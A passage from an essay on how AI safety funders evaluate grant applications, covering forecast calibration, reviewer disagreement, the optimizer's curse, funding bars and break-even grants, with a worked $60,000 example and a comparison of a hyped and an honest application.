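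LawrenceC adds stories of failed predictions. A workshop organiser told him in 2015 that he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety, but he went on to work at several safety organisations. Beth Barnes decided after an unsuccessful internship that technical research didn't suit her, but later ran an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center. As a manager, Barnes has felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after long work trials, partly because people's results depended on how much attention she had given them. These stories leave out people who gave up after a rejection, so we can't tell how often the rejection was right.

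Predictions can also look accurate because they help bring about the outcome. Virginia Tech (2020) describes a study of professional baseball in which players' initial draft order was still linked to promotions at least six years later, even though it helped predict performance only early in their careers. Similarly, a newcomer with a high score may get a grant, then a mentor, then a job, and the funder will count the job as evidence that the score was right.

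### What became of 23 grants

For projects, the closest thing to a check on a safety funder is Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He looked up the recipients of grants from two rounds, in November 2018 and April 2019, at least two years after the fund had made them. His sorting of the grants was as follows:

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
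| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. Excluding the six grants with little information raises the rate to 65%. With those six included, the true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 74%, depending on how they went. Sempere puts the success rate at 30% to 40%, which is closer to the share of money that went to successful grants (41%) than to the share of grants that succeeded. He found this rate "intuitively disappointing" but noted that it may be right for a fund that takes large risks in the hope of a few great successes.

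To judge the fund's forecasting, the balance between grants that beat expectations and grants that fell short matters more than the success rate. There were six of each, so among the grants with a known outcome there is no sign that the fund was too optimistic. But this depends on one person's view, in hindsight, of what the fund should have expected, and on the six grants whose outcomes are unknown. Sempere first took an empty search result as a sign of failure, then followed up on some grants and found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

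Sempere deliberately kept the work quick, and he kept most of the individual assessments private to spare the grantees, so outsiders can't check them. His published assessment of a grant to Robert Miles shows what "successful" means here. Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average audience rose from about 20,000 views to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but he noted that nobody knew whether the videos led anyone to become a researcher or a donor.

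He also observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. He gives no numbers, but this fits with employers telling MATS that they preferred people they had already seen at work.

### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

Sempere had to guess what the fund expected. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began recording its expectations as probabilities in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. A grant investigator might write that there is a 70% chance the grantee will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date, or an 80% chance that the funder will want to renew the grant. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports the outcomes of 743 of the 2,850 forecasts.

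A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Open Philanthropy's staff came close to this over most of the scale but were overconfident at the extremes. Events they gave less than a 10% chance (6% on average) happened 12% of the time. Events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of those forecasts.

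Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. About half of the 743 predicted events happened, so someone who answered "50%" every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated and no help to anybody. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the forecast p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

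$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Open Philanthropy's score was 0.217. It is possible to split this into its parts:

$$0.217 \approx \underbrace{0.250}_{\text{always guessing the average}} + \underbrace{0.004}_{\text{poor calibration}} - \underbrace{0.037}_{\text{resolution}}$$

Prieto reports the resolution of 0.037, and the 0.004 for miscalibration is the remainder. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, and its maximum here was 0.25. So miscalibration barely worsened the staff's score, but their forecasts distinguished successes from failures only slightly. A calibrated forecaster who always said either 68% or 32% would have had the same Brier score. Untrained volunteers in their first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament,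 scored about 0.21, although on different questions.

Staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. More research on each might improve the resolution, but Prieto was unsure whether it would be worth their time. Forecasts about distant events were as accurate as those about near ones, possibly because staff avoided distant questions that looked too hard.

The funder's true record may be worse than 0.217. The person who made a forecast usually also scored it, and could have judged ambiguous cases in their own favor. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring. The forecasts cover all of the funder's areas, including vaccines and hen welfare, so we can't tell from them how well it predicts the results of AI safety grants. Most are also about milestones rather than reductions in risk.

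### When several people rate the same work

Funders can check whether a project reached a milestone on time, but they have no date or right answer for checking a prediction of a safety project's value. They can only compare several people's judgments of the same project. If those judgments differ widely, most must be far from the truth, though people who agree may also all be wrong.

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers whom Sempere respected each spent one to two hours comparing 15 research documents, two at a time. An app turned each person's comparisons into a scale of value. The results varied greatly between people, and the same person gave inconsistent answers when similar comparisons came up in a different form. The researchers also disagreed about how much research varies in value. One rated the best document about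 130,000 times as valuable as the worst (5.1 orders of magnitude), and another rated it about 4 trillion times as valuable (12.6 orders of magnitude).

Later that year, Sempere repeated the exercise with grants. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), he had six researchers value the nine large AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2018. He recommends such methods for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements. He advises spending more time on important decisions and modelling the path from each grant to its impact.

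A more recent test had ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judge 135 research proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, generated the proposals with an AI model. Four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, taking about six minutes per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The measure was how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of somebody outside the pair:

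| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not improve agreement overall, and only the confident judgements, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion, rose clearly above the 50% expected by chance. When a confident researcher also scored one proposal at least two points above the other, agreement rose to 83%, but there were only 19 such comparisons.

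Recordings of the discussions explain some of the disagreement. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one was unaware of earlier work. A funder could fix these problems by allowing more time. But more careful reading won't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a project valuable.

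Reviewers might agree more when judging a real applicant pool. Baig and colleagues had filtered the proposals for quality, which left few obviously bad ones to agree about, and researchers sometimes judged work outside their speciality.

AI models did no better. On 92 pairs of proposals where a confident researcher saw a large difference, other researchers agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest were within the range of chance. *TastyBench* (2025) tested whether models can predict how fast papers gain citations. Leading models also did badly on this test, though the paper expresses doubt that citations are a good measure of research quality. Baig and colleagues measured only whether judges agree, so the preferred proposals might not have produced better results if carried out.

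Disagreement is common in ordinary peer review too. LawrenceC mentions a paper from the safety organisation Redwood Research that received initial scores of 3, 5 and 9. Committees usually discuss such cases until members agree, but some members may just be deferring to others. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues argue in *Social Influence among Experts* that the quality of a committee's decisions depends crucially on how its members influence one another, and they ran a field experiment among scientific reviewers to measure that influence. A funder can find out how far its advisers independently agree by collecting their scores before they talk.

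### The optimizer's curse

Funders choose the projects with the highest ratings. When ratings are noisy, a top rating usually reflects both a project's quality and some overestimation, so the top-rated projects are overestimated on average, even if the ratings as a whole are unbiased. This is called the optimizer's curse. The anonymous researcher in LawrenceC's post uses it to explain why the newcomers with the highest early scores mostly stayed level or slipped.

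Suppose ten projects are each worth exactly 10 units, and a funder's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 4. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 16 on average. With 100 such projects, it will be about 20, so a funder who picks the project with the highest estimate will expect about twice what the project is worth.

In practice projects do differ, so the remedy is to move each estimate part of the way towards the average of similar projects:

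$$\text{Adjusted estimate} = \mu + w\,(\text{estimate} - \mu), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Here μ is the average value of similar projects, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. If projects differ a lot and the estimate is accurate, w is close to 1 and the estimate hardly changes. If the estimate is mostly noise, w is close to 0.

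Take three projects of a kind that is worth 10 units on average, with τ = 3. The first is speculative, the second is more conventional, and the third extends work that the applicant has already done:

| Project | First estimate | Error (σ) | Weight (w) | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative | 20 | 6 | 0.20 | 12.0 |
| Conventional | 18 | 4 | 0.36 | 12.9 |
| Extension | 16 | 2 | 0.69 | 14.2 |

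The adjustment reverses the order. If all three estimates had been equally uncertain, it would have kept the order and only brought the values closer together.

A funder can estimate w by having two people score the same projects independently. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation between their scores is equal to w. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the 53% agreement in *TASTE* corresponds to a w of only 0.09, which would turn an estimate of 20 into 10.9. The 68% agreement for confident judgements after discussion corresponds to a w of 0.54, which would turn the same estimate into 15.4. If both people have heard the same rumour about an applicant, their errors will be related and the estimate of w will be too high.

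Using more raters reduces the error. The average of four independent ratings has half the error of a single rating, so for the conventional project σ would fall from 4 to 2 and w would rise from 0.36 to 0.69. If the average rating were still 18, the adjusted estimate would be 15.5 instead of 12.9.

Estimates of risk reduction can be wrong by a factor of 100, so it makes more sense to adjust their logarithms. The hypothetical detection method from earlier had an estimated effect of 42 in a million, about 170 times the 0.25 in a million that half a year of average research achieves. With w = 0.36, the factor of 170 becomes 170^0.36, or about 6, which lowers the estimate to about 1.6 in a million, equivalent to about three years of average research instead of 85. The true value is as likely to be above this estimate as below it. The expected value is higher, because a small chance that the project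 really is worth 85 years raises the average more than an equally small chance of a very low value reduces it.

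## Is the project better than the next use of the money?

A project can have a solid positive estimated impact and still not deserve a grant, because the same money might do more good elsewhere. Funders therefore compare the project's value per dollar with a funding bar, the lowest value per dollar they would still support.

Suppose a funder has $100,000 for three applicants and hands it out in steps of $20,000. The table gives the value of each further step, in invented units:

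| Applicant | First $20,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The funder does best by always paying for the most valuable step left. That means funding the steps worth 10 and 8 units from A, then 7 and 6 from B, then 5 from A. A grant to C would do some good, but C gets nothing because the funder would have to give up A's third step, losing 5 units to gain 3. The bar is 5 units per $20,000. With $160,000, the funder could also pay for B's third step and two steps for C, and the bar would fall to 3. C's project is the same in both cases, so a rejection may reflect the budget and the other applicants more than it reflects C.

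*Prioritization when size matters* describes the same rule with two curves. The value of an extra dollar falls as an activity gets more money, and funders should stop when it equals the value of that dollar elsewhere. How fast it falls depends on the activity. A researcher working alone has no use for a second salary but might benefit from a second batch of computing time.

### Curves and break-even grants

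The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes a similar calculation in its grant rounds, using a procedure called the S-process. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that recommenders state, for each application, the value of an additional dollar at every level of funding. The software requires these value curves to stay level or fall as funding increases, and it allocates money to the highest values first. The funder, Jaan Tallinn, draws similar curves to show how much he wants to defer to each recommender, and he can adjust the final amounts.

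*Lightcone Commons* uses the same method and splits the cost when funders agree. Suppose one funder has $3 million to give and wants a project to get up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and wants it to get up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, paying $75,000 and $25,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. A rule like this gives funders less reason to hide their plans and wait for someone else to pay.

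The S-process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). In that round, the Charter Cities Institute received a recommendation of $119,000 although two recommenders publicly opposed it. The Long-Term Future Fund similarly tended to make a grant if one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, on the theory that individual excitement is better at finding the rare great success. But the most favourable of a dozen opinions is likely to be an overestimate, because of the optimizer's curse. The rule makes most sense when the enthusiast has looked at the project more closely than the others.

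Drawing good curves takes more time than recommenders have. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes his fourth round as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. More than 200 applications remained after a first filter. The fund expects recommenders to spend about 30 hours, or nine minutes per application. He has sometimes spent several times that and still felt short of time.

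*Enhance funding applications* suggests that applicants draw the curve themselves, since they know best what they could do with half the money. They would give the project's value at each funding level as a share of its maximum value. This would show the funder the shape of the curve, but the funder would still have to estimate the maximum value. Applicants who want the full amount would also have a reason to understate the value of partial funding.

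Most grantmakers use quicker methods. In 2023 one manager of the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that he and his colleagues made explicit back-of-the-envelope calculations for 5% to 20% of grants. Another manager had made them for classes of grants, such as those to independent researchers or for websites, and then applied rough rules to individual cases.

Linchuan Zhang, also a manager there, more often compared a grant with a "breakeven" grant, one that only just deserved the money. If the grant cost X times as much as the break-even one, Zhang asked whether C grants like it would be better than X × C break-even grants, choosing C to make both numbers whole. If a project costs $60,000 and a break-even grant costs $40,000, X is 1.5 and C can be 2. Zhang would then ask whether two such projects would be better than three break-even ones, which would also cost $120,000 in total.

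An advantage of this method is that shared errors cancel. If a manager overestimates the value of all interpretability research by a factor of two, they will overrate two interpretability projects equally when comparing them. The errors no longer cancel when the manager compares an interpretability project with a series of videos. The manager also needs to remember accurately what a break-even grant looks like, which is harder when the funding bar keeps changing.

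Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe such a comparison in the fund's report on its grants from May 2023 to March 2024. The fund gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 to support him during a master's degree at Stanford. Some managers doubted his research plans and the value of funding master's degrees. The managers compared him with MATS graduates who would only just have received funding, and judged that he was better at setting his own direction, though he might have less mentoring in alignment. The comparison produced no number, but it made the managers consider a realistic alternative use of the money.

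### How the bar has moved

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund made 327 grants and accepted 37.4% of applications. Applications rose from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023, while the money available for such projects shrank. The managers raised their bar for funding at the end of 2022. By their own scores, 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would have fallen below the new bar. In July 2023 the fund had about $993,000 left, roughly one month's spending, and put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that cleared the bar.

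Zhang and colleagues say the bar peaked around September 2023, then fell back to about its early 2023 level as donations came in. Near the peak, the fund had published a list of hypothetical projects it would narrowly reject. Zhang and colleagues later told donors to read these as projects the fund would narrowly accept. They also raised the bar for interpretability research, because people in that area could more easily find money and jobs elsewhere than before.

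In 2026, many funders expect much more money to become available. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give away, and that good places to spend it would then become scarcer than money. If so, the bar for funding will fall. A funder that can save should compare the least valuable grant it makes today with what the same money will buy later, so expecting a lower bar later is a reason to lower the bar now. Coefficient Giving has acted on this reasoning in another field, raising its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expects more donors in future. EA Funds wants a similar increase in AI funding, though it is also raising money for its own AI fund.

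Little evidence so far suggests that the funding bar has dropped. EA Funds gives no figure for its bar, and its new fund starts with about $1 million, enough for 16 projects at $60,000 each. The Long-Term Future Fund expects to spend its remaining balance without lowering its bar significantly. Mowshowitz says that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had more money than before but also much better projects. He would have been happy for his choices to receive "vastly more money" than the round contained.

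The budget can also depend on the applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute at most $15 million in its 2024 round, but the total came to $19.9 million. In 2025 it expected to distribute at most $20 million, but the total recommended was $34.3 million. This suggests that Tallinn gives more when recommenders find more projects worth funding.

### A $60,000 project from start to finish

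Consider an invented application from an early-career researcher who asks for $60,000 for a six-month project. The funder believes the following:

- The project has a 40% chance of success, and a success would be worth one quality-adjusted research year (QARY).
- If it succeeds, there is a 50% chance that nobody else would have delivered the same result in time.
- There is a 60% chance that the project needs the grant. Otherwise the researcher would do the same work on savings.
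- If the project doesn't go ahead, the researcher will do other safety work worth 0.05 QARYs.
- The grant raises the researcher's chance of entering the field by 10 percentage points. A career there would be worth 2 QARYs, half of which would not displace another candidate's work.

The estimate is then:

| Part | Calculation | QARYs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct value | 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Other safety work given up | 0.6 × 0.05 | −0.03 |
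| Career value | 0.10 × 2 × 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 0.19 |

Dividing by the cost gives 0.19 / 0.06 = 3.2 QARYs per $1 million. An applicant who counted gross benefits would claim 1 QARY for the project and 2 for the career. The total of 3 QARYs is 50 per $1 million, about sixteen times as much.

The 60% appears in the second row because the researcher gives up the other work only if they wouldn't have done the project without the grant. It doesn't appear in the career row because the 10 points are the difference between the researcher's prospects with and without the grant, which already accounts for the chance that they would have done the project anyway. Multiplying by 60% again would reduce the career value to 0.06 and the total to 0.15 QARYs, or 2.5 per $1 million. If the funder had instead estimated how much *doing the project* helps the researcher's career, the 60% would belong in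 that row.

Suppose the funding bar is 2.5 QARYs per $1 million, another invented figure. At 3.2, the project clears it. Now halve both the chance that the grant is needed and its effect on the career:

$$0.3 \times (0.4 \times 1 \times 0.5 - 0.05) + 0.05 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.045 + 0.05 = 0.095 \text{ QARYs}$$

The project is now worth 1.6 per $1 million, and the funder should reject it. The researcher and the plan haven't changed.

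The funder has to use the same method to set the bar as to estimate the project's impact. If it set the bar from gross claims, at 30 per $1 million for example, it would reject this project for having a net estimate. It also can't compare the 3.2 with the 340 per $1 million that the Center for AI Safety's model gives for undergraduate stipends, because that model doesn't deduct for displaced candidates.

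### Which input to check first

The next table shows how low each input can go before the project drops below the bar of 2.5, if the rest stay the same. It also gives a pessimistic and an optimistic value for each:

| Input | Pessimistic | Main estimate | Optimistic | Below the bar under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 20% | 40% | 60% | 27% |
| Chance that nobody else delivers in time | 25% | 50% | 75% | 33% |
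| Chance that the grant is needed | 30% | 60% | 90% | 33% |
| Rise in the chance of entering the field | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | 6 points |
| Career value on entering (QARYs) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Share that displaces nobody | 25% | 50% | 75% | 30% |
| QARYs per $1 million, all inputs together | 0.2 | 3.2 | 13.5 | |

When the inputs are varied one at a time, the chance of success and the chance that nobody else delivers in time look like the most sensitive, since a fall of a third in either puts the project below the bar. But the chance that the grant is needed can't really change alone. A researcher who would do the project on savings would gain the same skills and contacts without the grant, so the career effect should shrink in proportion. With that adjustment, the project drops below the bar if the chance that the grant is needed falls below 47%, only about a fifth less than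 the main estimate.

Finding out for certain whether the researcher needs the grant would be worth $24,000 to the funder on average. There is a 40% chance that the grant would change nothing, in which case the funder could spend the $60,000 on another project at its funding bar (0.4 × $60,000 = $24,000). By the same method, knowing in advance whether the project would succeed is worth about $19,000, and knowing whether somebody else would deliver in time is worth $16,000.

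The first of these is also the easiest to investigate. If a conversation about savings and past unpaid work revealed even a quarter of the unnecessary grants without wrongly rejecting anyone, it would be worth $6,000, far more than an hour of a grantmaker's time. The career value may be more uncertain, but the funder can't learn much about it in an hour.

The bar is also uncertain. If a funder could save the money instead, but expects new donors to lower the bar to 1.5 within a year, even the halved estimate of 1.6 is good enough to justify a grant now.

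### Should funders put numbers on all this?

Critics often object that explicit estimates look more accurate than they are. The project is worth 0.2 QARYs per $1 million with the pessimistic values in the table and 13.5 with the optimistic ones. The six inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the gap between the estimate of 3.2 and a bar of 2.5 is still small compared with any reasonable margin of error. Adjusting for noise can eliminate that gap. If similar projects average 2 QARYs per $1 million and the estimate gets a weight of 0.36, the adjusted figure is 2.4, just under the bar.

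People who make these estimates also tend to leave out whatever they can't count. The calculation above omits mentors' time and the chance that the research does harm. Zhang and colleagues describe a $40,000 grant to turn research on steering language models into an academic paper. Better steering might also speed up AI development, and the managers often found such trade-offs hard to reason about. Zhang guessed that they had made the right decision.

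Some benefits are also hard to count. The fund gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains about 15 websites and other projects for people interested in AI safety. Oliver Habryka, then one of the fund's managers, wasn't particularly enthusiastic about any single project, but he had heard of many people the group had helped in various ways. An estimate that assessed each website separately would have missed most of what he valued. Two other managers examined the application in detail and doubted that it met the bar, and it passed only after a vote.

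Even the S-process has this difficulty. Mowshowitz complains that recommenders have to combine many conflicting considerations into one figure, the value of the next dollar. He sees no way to avoid this without making the process still more complicated.

Rethink Priorities, announcing a fund that covers several causes, argues that doing without a model is worse than using one. Funders would still need moral judgements, attitudes to risk and guesses about the facts, and would have to apply them consistently to every option in their heads. It considers this impossible in practice and thinks people fall back on whatever considerations are most salient. When the assumptions are written down, other people can challenge them and see how much each one matters. Rethink Priorities also advised users to put "very little trust" in the default numbers of its earlier model, but the two positions are compatible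 because a model can show which assumptions affect the answer most even when nobody knows their true values.

One of Habryka's grants shows where the two sides differ. He recommended $220,000 for a year of research by Alexander Turner, although he had long been unexcited about Turner's research directions. Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected, and Habryka thought it especially important to reward work that showed his own view to be at least partly wrong. He would probably have rejected the grant if he had estimated the research's value from his own view of its direction. Defenders of explicit numbers can reply that the estimate should in principle have included the chance that Habryka was mistaken, but people are likely to forget such a term, and it is hard to quantify.

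A short calculation is worth making for most grants because it takes a few minutes and can reveal that a claim describes gross impact or that a discount was applied twice. The further the result is from the bar, the more weight it should have in the decision. A funder with a bar of 2.5 can reasonably reject a project at 0.2 unless somebody can name a large benefit that the estimate omits. At 3.2, the funder should treat the project as a close call, check whether the researcher needs the money, and then weigh the considerations that haven't been quantified.

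## How can an applicant state impact and career benefit honestly?

A funder mostly has to ask applicants whether they need the money, and applicants have an obvious reason to exaggerate. They have the same reason to overstate their chance of success and the importance of the problem, and to understate the number of rivals. Most of the evidence on exaggeration comes from medicine and academic science, where researchers have studied many thousands of applications.

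### Promotional words and success

*Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) covers the abstracts of 901,717 projects that NIH funded between 1985 and 2020. It identifies 139 adjectives, such as "groundbreaking", "critical" and "transformative", that writers often use to promote their work without adding information. The share of abstracts containing at least one of these words rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. The study includes no rejected applications, so it can't show whether the words helped applicants get funding.

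In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted the same 139 words in both funded and rejected proposals. They had 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark and 3,210 from one American university to NIH and the US National Science Foundation (NSF). At the Danish foundation, the predicted chance of funding rose from 11% for the least promotional proposals to 21% for the most promotional, after allowing for the applicant's age, gender, publications and earlier grants. Each extra percentage point of promotional words went with 46% higher odds of funding. At that rate, going from 11% to 21% takes about two extra percentage points, or 57 words in a proposal of average length.

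Adding 57 adjectives would not necessarily double an applicant's chances. Peng and colleagues found that the more promotional proposals also drew on more unusual combinations of earlier research. That measure of novelty did not itself predict funding, so it can't explain the link between promotional language and funding, but other differences in quality or writing skill might. When they replaced the promotional words with neutral synonyms, software rated the text as less positive, but no reviewer read the altered proposals.

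*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (2024) reports a similar link in 11,535 biomedical applications, but it adds little independent evidence because it covers two of the same funders and uses the same word list. In these applications, promotional words made up 1.2% of the text for the youngest applicants and 0.8% for the oldest. Applicants who asked for the most money also used more of them than those who asked for the least.

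These studies count adjectives, so they don't measure how many claims are false. A method described as "novel" may be new, and an applicant can greatly overstate a project's impact in neutral words.

Funders may be encouraging the style. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) covers 16,495 NIH funding announcements, which contain 138 of the 139 words. The words became 41% more frequent between 1992 and 2020, and 55 of them followed a similar trend in applications. Applicants may be copying the announcements, but the study didn't match individual announcements with the applications they attracted.

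### Impact statements in Britain and Australia

In 2009 the British research councils began requiring applicants to state how their research would benefit people outside universities. According to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*, applicants had to write a two-page Pathways to Impact plan and a summary of up to 4,000 characters. The Australian Research Council asked for a short statement.

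Chubb and Watermeyer (2017), in *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, interviewed 50 academics about the impact statements in grant applications. They were senior staff at two research-intensive universities, one in the UK and one in Australia, and some had reviewed statements as well as written them. Many described embellishment as normal. A British professor said, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." Another, asked in effect whether they would believe such a statement, said no, but that it would help to get the money. An Australian lecturer disagreed that this was lying and called it being imaginative. The pressure to embellish was greatest in subjects with no obvious practical use, such as theoretical physics and literary theory.

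*Impact sensationalism* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016) quotes a reply from Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council. He said, without giving figures, that a few proposals went too far but most were accurate, and that expert reviewers could recognise implausible claims. Chubb and Watermeyer's interviews can't show how common exaggeration was either, because the 50 people they interviewed at two universities may not be typical. Times Higher Education nevertheless reported that academics "routinely lie and exaggerate". Chubb and Watermeyer complained that sensational headlines had gone beyond their findings.

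The rules let British applicants who saw no route to impact use the form to explain why. Interviewees still felt that they had to embellish, and those who had reviewed applications disagreed about whether the impact statement affected decisions. Even with permission to be candid, applicants are unlikely to do so if they expect to lose marks for it.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the councils, dropped the form on 1 March 2020. The notice *Pathways to Impact* explains that the change would reduce bureaucracy and that impact had become a core consideration throughout applications, but it doesn't mention exaggeration. The University of Westminster's *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals* adds that UKRI had found the statements of little benefit in funding decisions. Reviewers at the engineering council still assessed impact as part of a proposal's quality,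 so applicants still had a reason to oversell it. In January 2022 UKRI opened a consultation because researchers kept asking how to address impact, and said it did not intend to bring the form back. The consultation covered how applicants and reviewers handled impact and did not examine whether applications had become more honest.

### What an honest application contains

Open Philanthropy's advice on "reasoning transparency", written by Muehlhauser, is meant to help readers work out how far a document should change their minds. His main recommendations are to open with a summary of the key points, show which considerations matter most, and state how confident you are in each major claim and what supports it. He doesn't recommend doing this for everything, and he thinks the 125 endnotes in a GiveWell review of one malaria charity are more than most analyses need. In a short application, applicants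 should focus on the few numbers that could change the decision.

The sample sentences below come from the application for the invented $60,000 project, which would build a test of whether AI agents report their own mistakes.

An applicant can start by separating the value of the research, the value to their career, and what they gain privately. Otherwise a reader may count the same benefit twice or mistake a salary for impact. For example, an applicant might write, "I expect about half of the benefit to come from the test and half from what I would learn. The salary makes the work possible but is not a further benefit."

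The applicant can then say what they will do if the funder refuses. The funder has reason to doubt this answer, so it should include a detail that somebody could check. For example, "If you refuse, I will probably accept a six-month contract on another safety project. Its director is holding the offer open until 1 December."

An applicant can name the people who do similar work, because "Nobody else is working on this" may only mean that the applicant hasn't looked. In a review of insomnia treatments, Muehlhauser said he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five relevant papers. An applicant can do the same: "I searched recent papers and asked two researchers. I found two related projects and am 70% confident that there is no third."

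An applicant can give a range and explain where it comes from, since a single figure doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Muehlhauser once published cost estimates with a warning that they came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten. An applicant could write, "I put the chance of success at 40%, though people who know the field better might say 20% or 60%. This is a guess based on two similar projects, one of which failed."

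The application should also say how the project could fail or do harm. A good reviewer will think of the main problems anyway, and naming them lets the reviewer see whether the applicant has a plan for them. For example, an applicant might write, "Agents may learn to recognise the test. Developers might also trust an agent too much because it scored well, so I would publish the kinds of mistake that the test misses."

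Applicants can be honest by declaring their interests, including beliefs they held before they started. Muehlhauser wrote in a report on consciousness that he had already accepted its four main assumptions when he began, and that confirmation bias might explain why he ended up more convinced. Applicants often have more practical interests to declare, such as "I hope to work for the company whose agents I would test first."

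Finally, an applicant can make two or three dated forecasts that the funder can check without agreeing on what the project was worth. For example, an applicant might write, "I expect to release the test by 30 June 2027 (80%), and I expect a developer to publish results from it by the end of that year (25%)."

### The same project, described twice

Here is how the researcher might describe the project under pressure to impress:

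> This groundbreaking project will deliver the first rigorous test of whether AI agents report their own mistakes, a critical and neglected problem. Leading AI companies will use the test to make their systems safer, substantially reducing catastrophic risk. Nobody else is doing this work, and it cannot go ahead without your support. The grant will also launch my career in AI safety and give the field a dedicated researcher for decades to come.

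An honest version could read:

> I want to build a test of whether AI agents report their own mistakes. I think there is a 40% chance that developers could use it, though better-informed people might say 20% or 60%. Two other groups have related projects, and I think there is a 50% chance that one of them would produce something as useful in time. If you refuse, I will probably (60%) take a contract on another safety project. Otherwise I would do this one on savings. The most likely failure is that agents learn to recognise the test. A good score could also give developers false confidence, so I would publish what the test misses. About half of the benefit I expect is to my career. I think the grant would raise my chance of long-term safety work from 50% to 60%, but I am less sure of this than of my other estimates. I hope to work for one of the developers that could use the test. I expect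 to release it by 30 June 2027 (80%).

The second version is more than twice as long, but it still fits the 250 words that Coefficient Giving allows for a career proposal.

The career claim changes most. An applicant who writes "launch my career" credits the grant with the whole career, despite having an even chance of one without it. In the honest version, the applicant claims only that the grant raises that chance by ten percentage points. Replacing "will use" with a 40% chance of use removes three fifths of the direct value, and acknowledging the two rival groups halves what remains. The applicant might be able to defend "the first rigorous test" by defining the test narrowly enough, but a funder needs to know whether equally useful work is coming, even if it isn't identical.

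The claim "It cannot go ahead without your support" is wrong, because there is a 40% chance that the researcher would pay for the project from savings. Correcting this claim is riskier for the applicant than making the other corrections. Mentioning the contract lets the funder subtract the other safety work that the researcher would give up.

The applicant could keep the adjective "critical" if they gave a reason for it, for example that companies already let agents work for hours without supervision. Removing only the adjectives would have made the first version sound more modest but left every exaggerated claim in place.

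The honest version doesn't include a total in research years. The funder can set values for a successful test, a career and the discount for displacing other candidates, and use the same values for every applicant. If applicants chose their own values, their totals would mostly reflect those choices.

### When the main benefit is training

Now take an applicant with a physics PhD who wants to learn to do interpretability research:

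> The main benefit of this grant would be my training. I have never trained a large model. Over six months I would repeat three published experiments with a mentor who has agreed to meet me weekly. I do not expect new results. I put my chance of getting a safety research job within a year at 40%, compared with 25% if I study in the evenings instead. If I find by month four that I am not good at this work, I will return to physics.

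This candour helps in an application for a career grant. A funder such as Coefficient Giving can see from the paragraph which career path the grant might open, though the applicant still has to say what they would work on and how it could reduce risk. The plan also makes sense as training, because a beginner can check their results against the published ones. If the applicant presented the same plan as original research, a reviewer would reject it because all three experiments have already been done.

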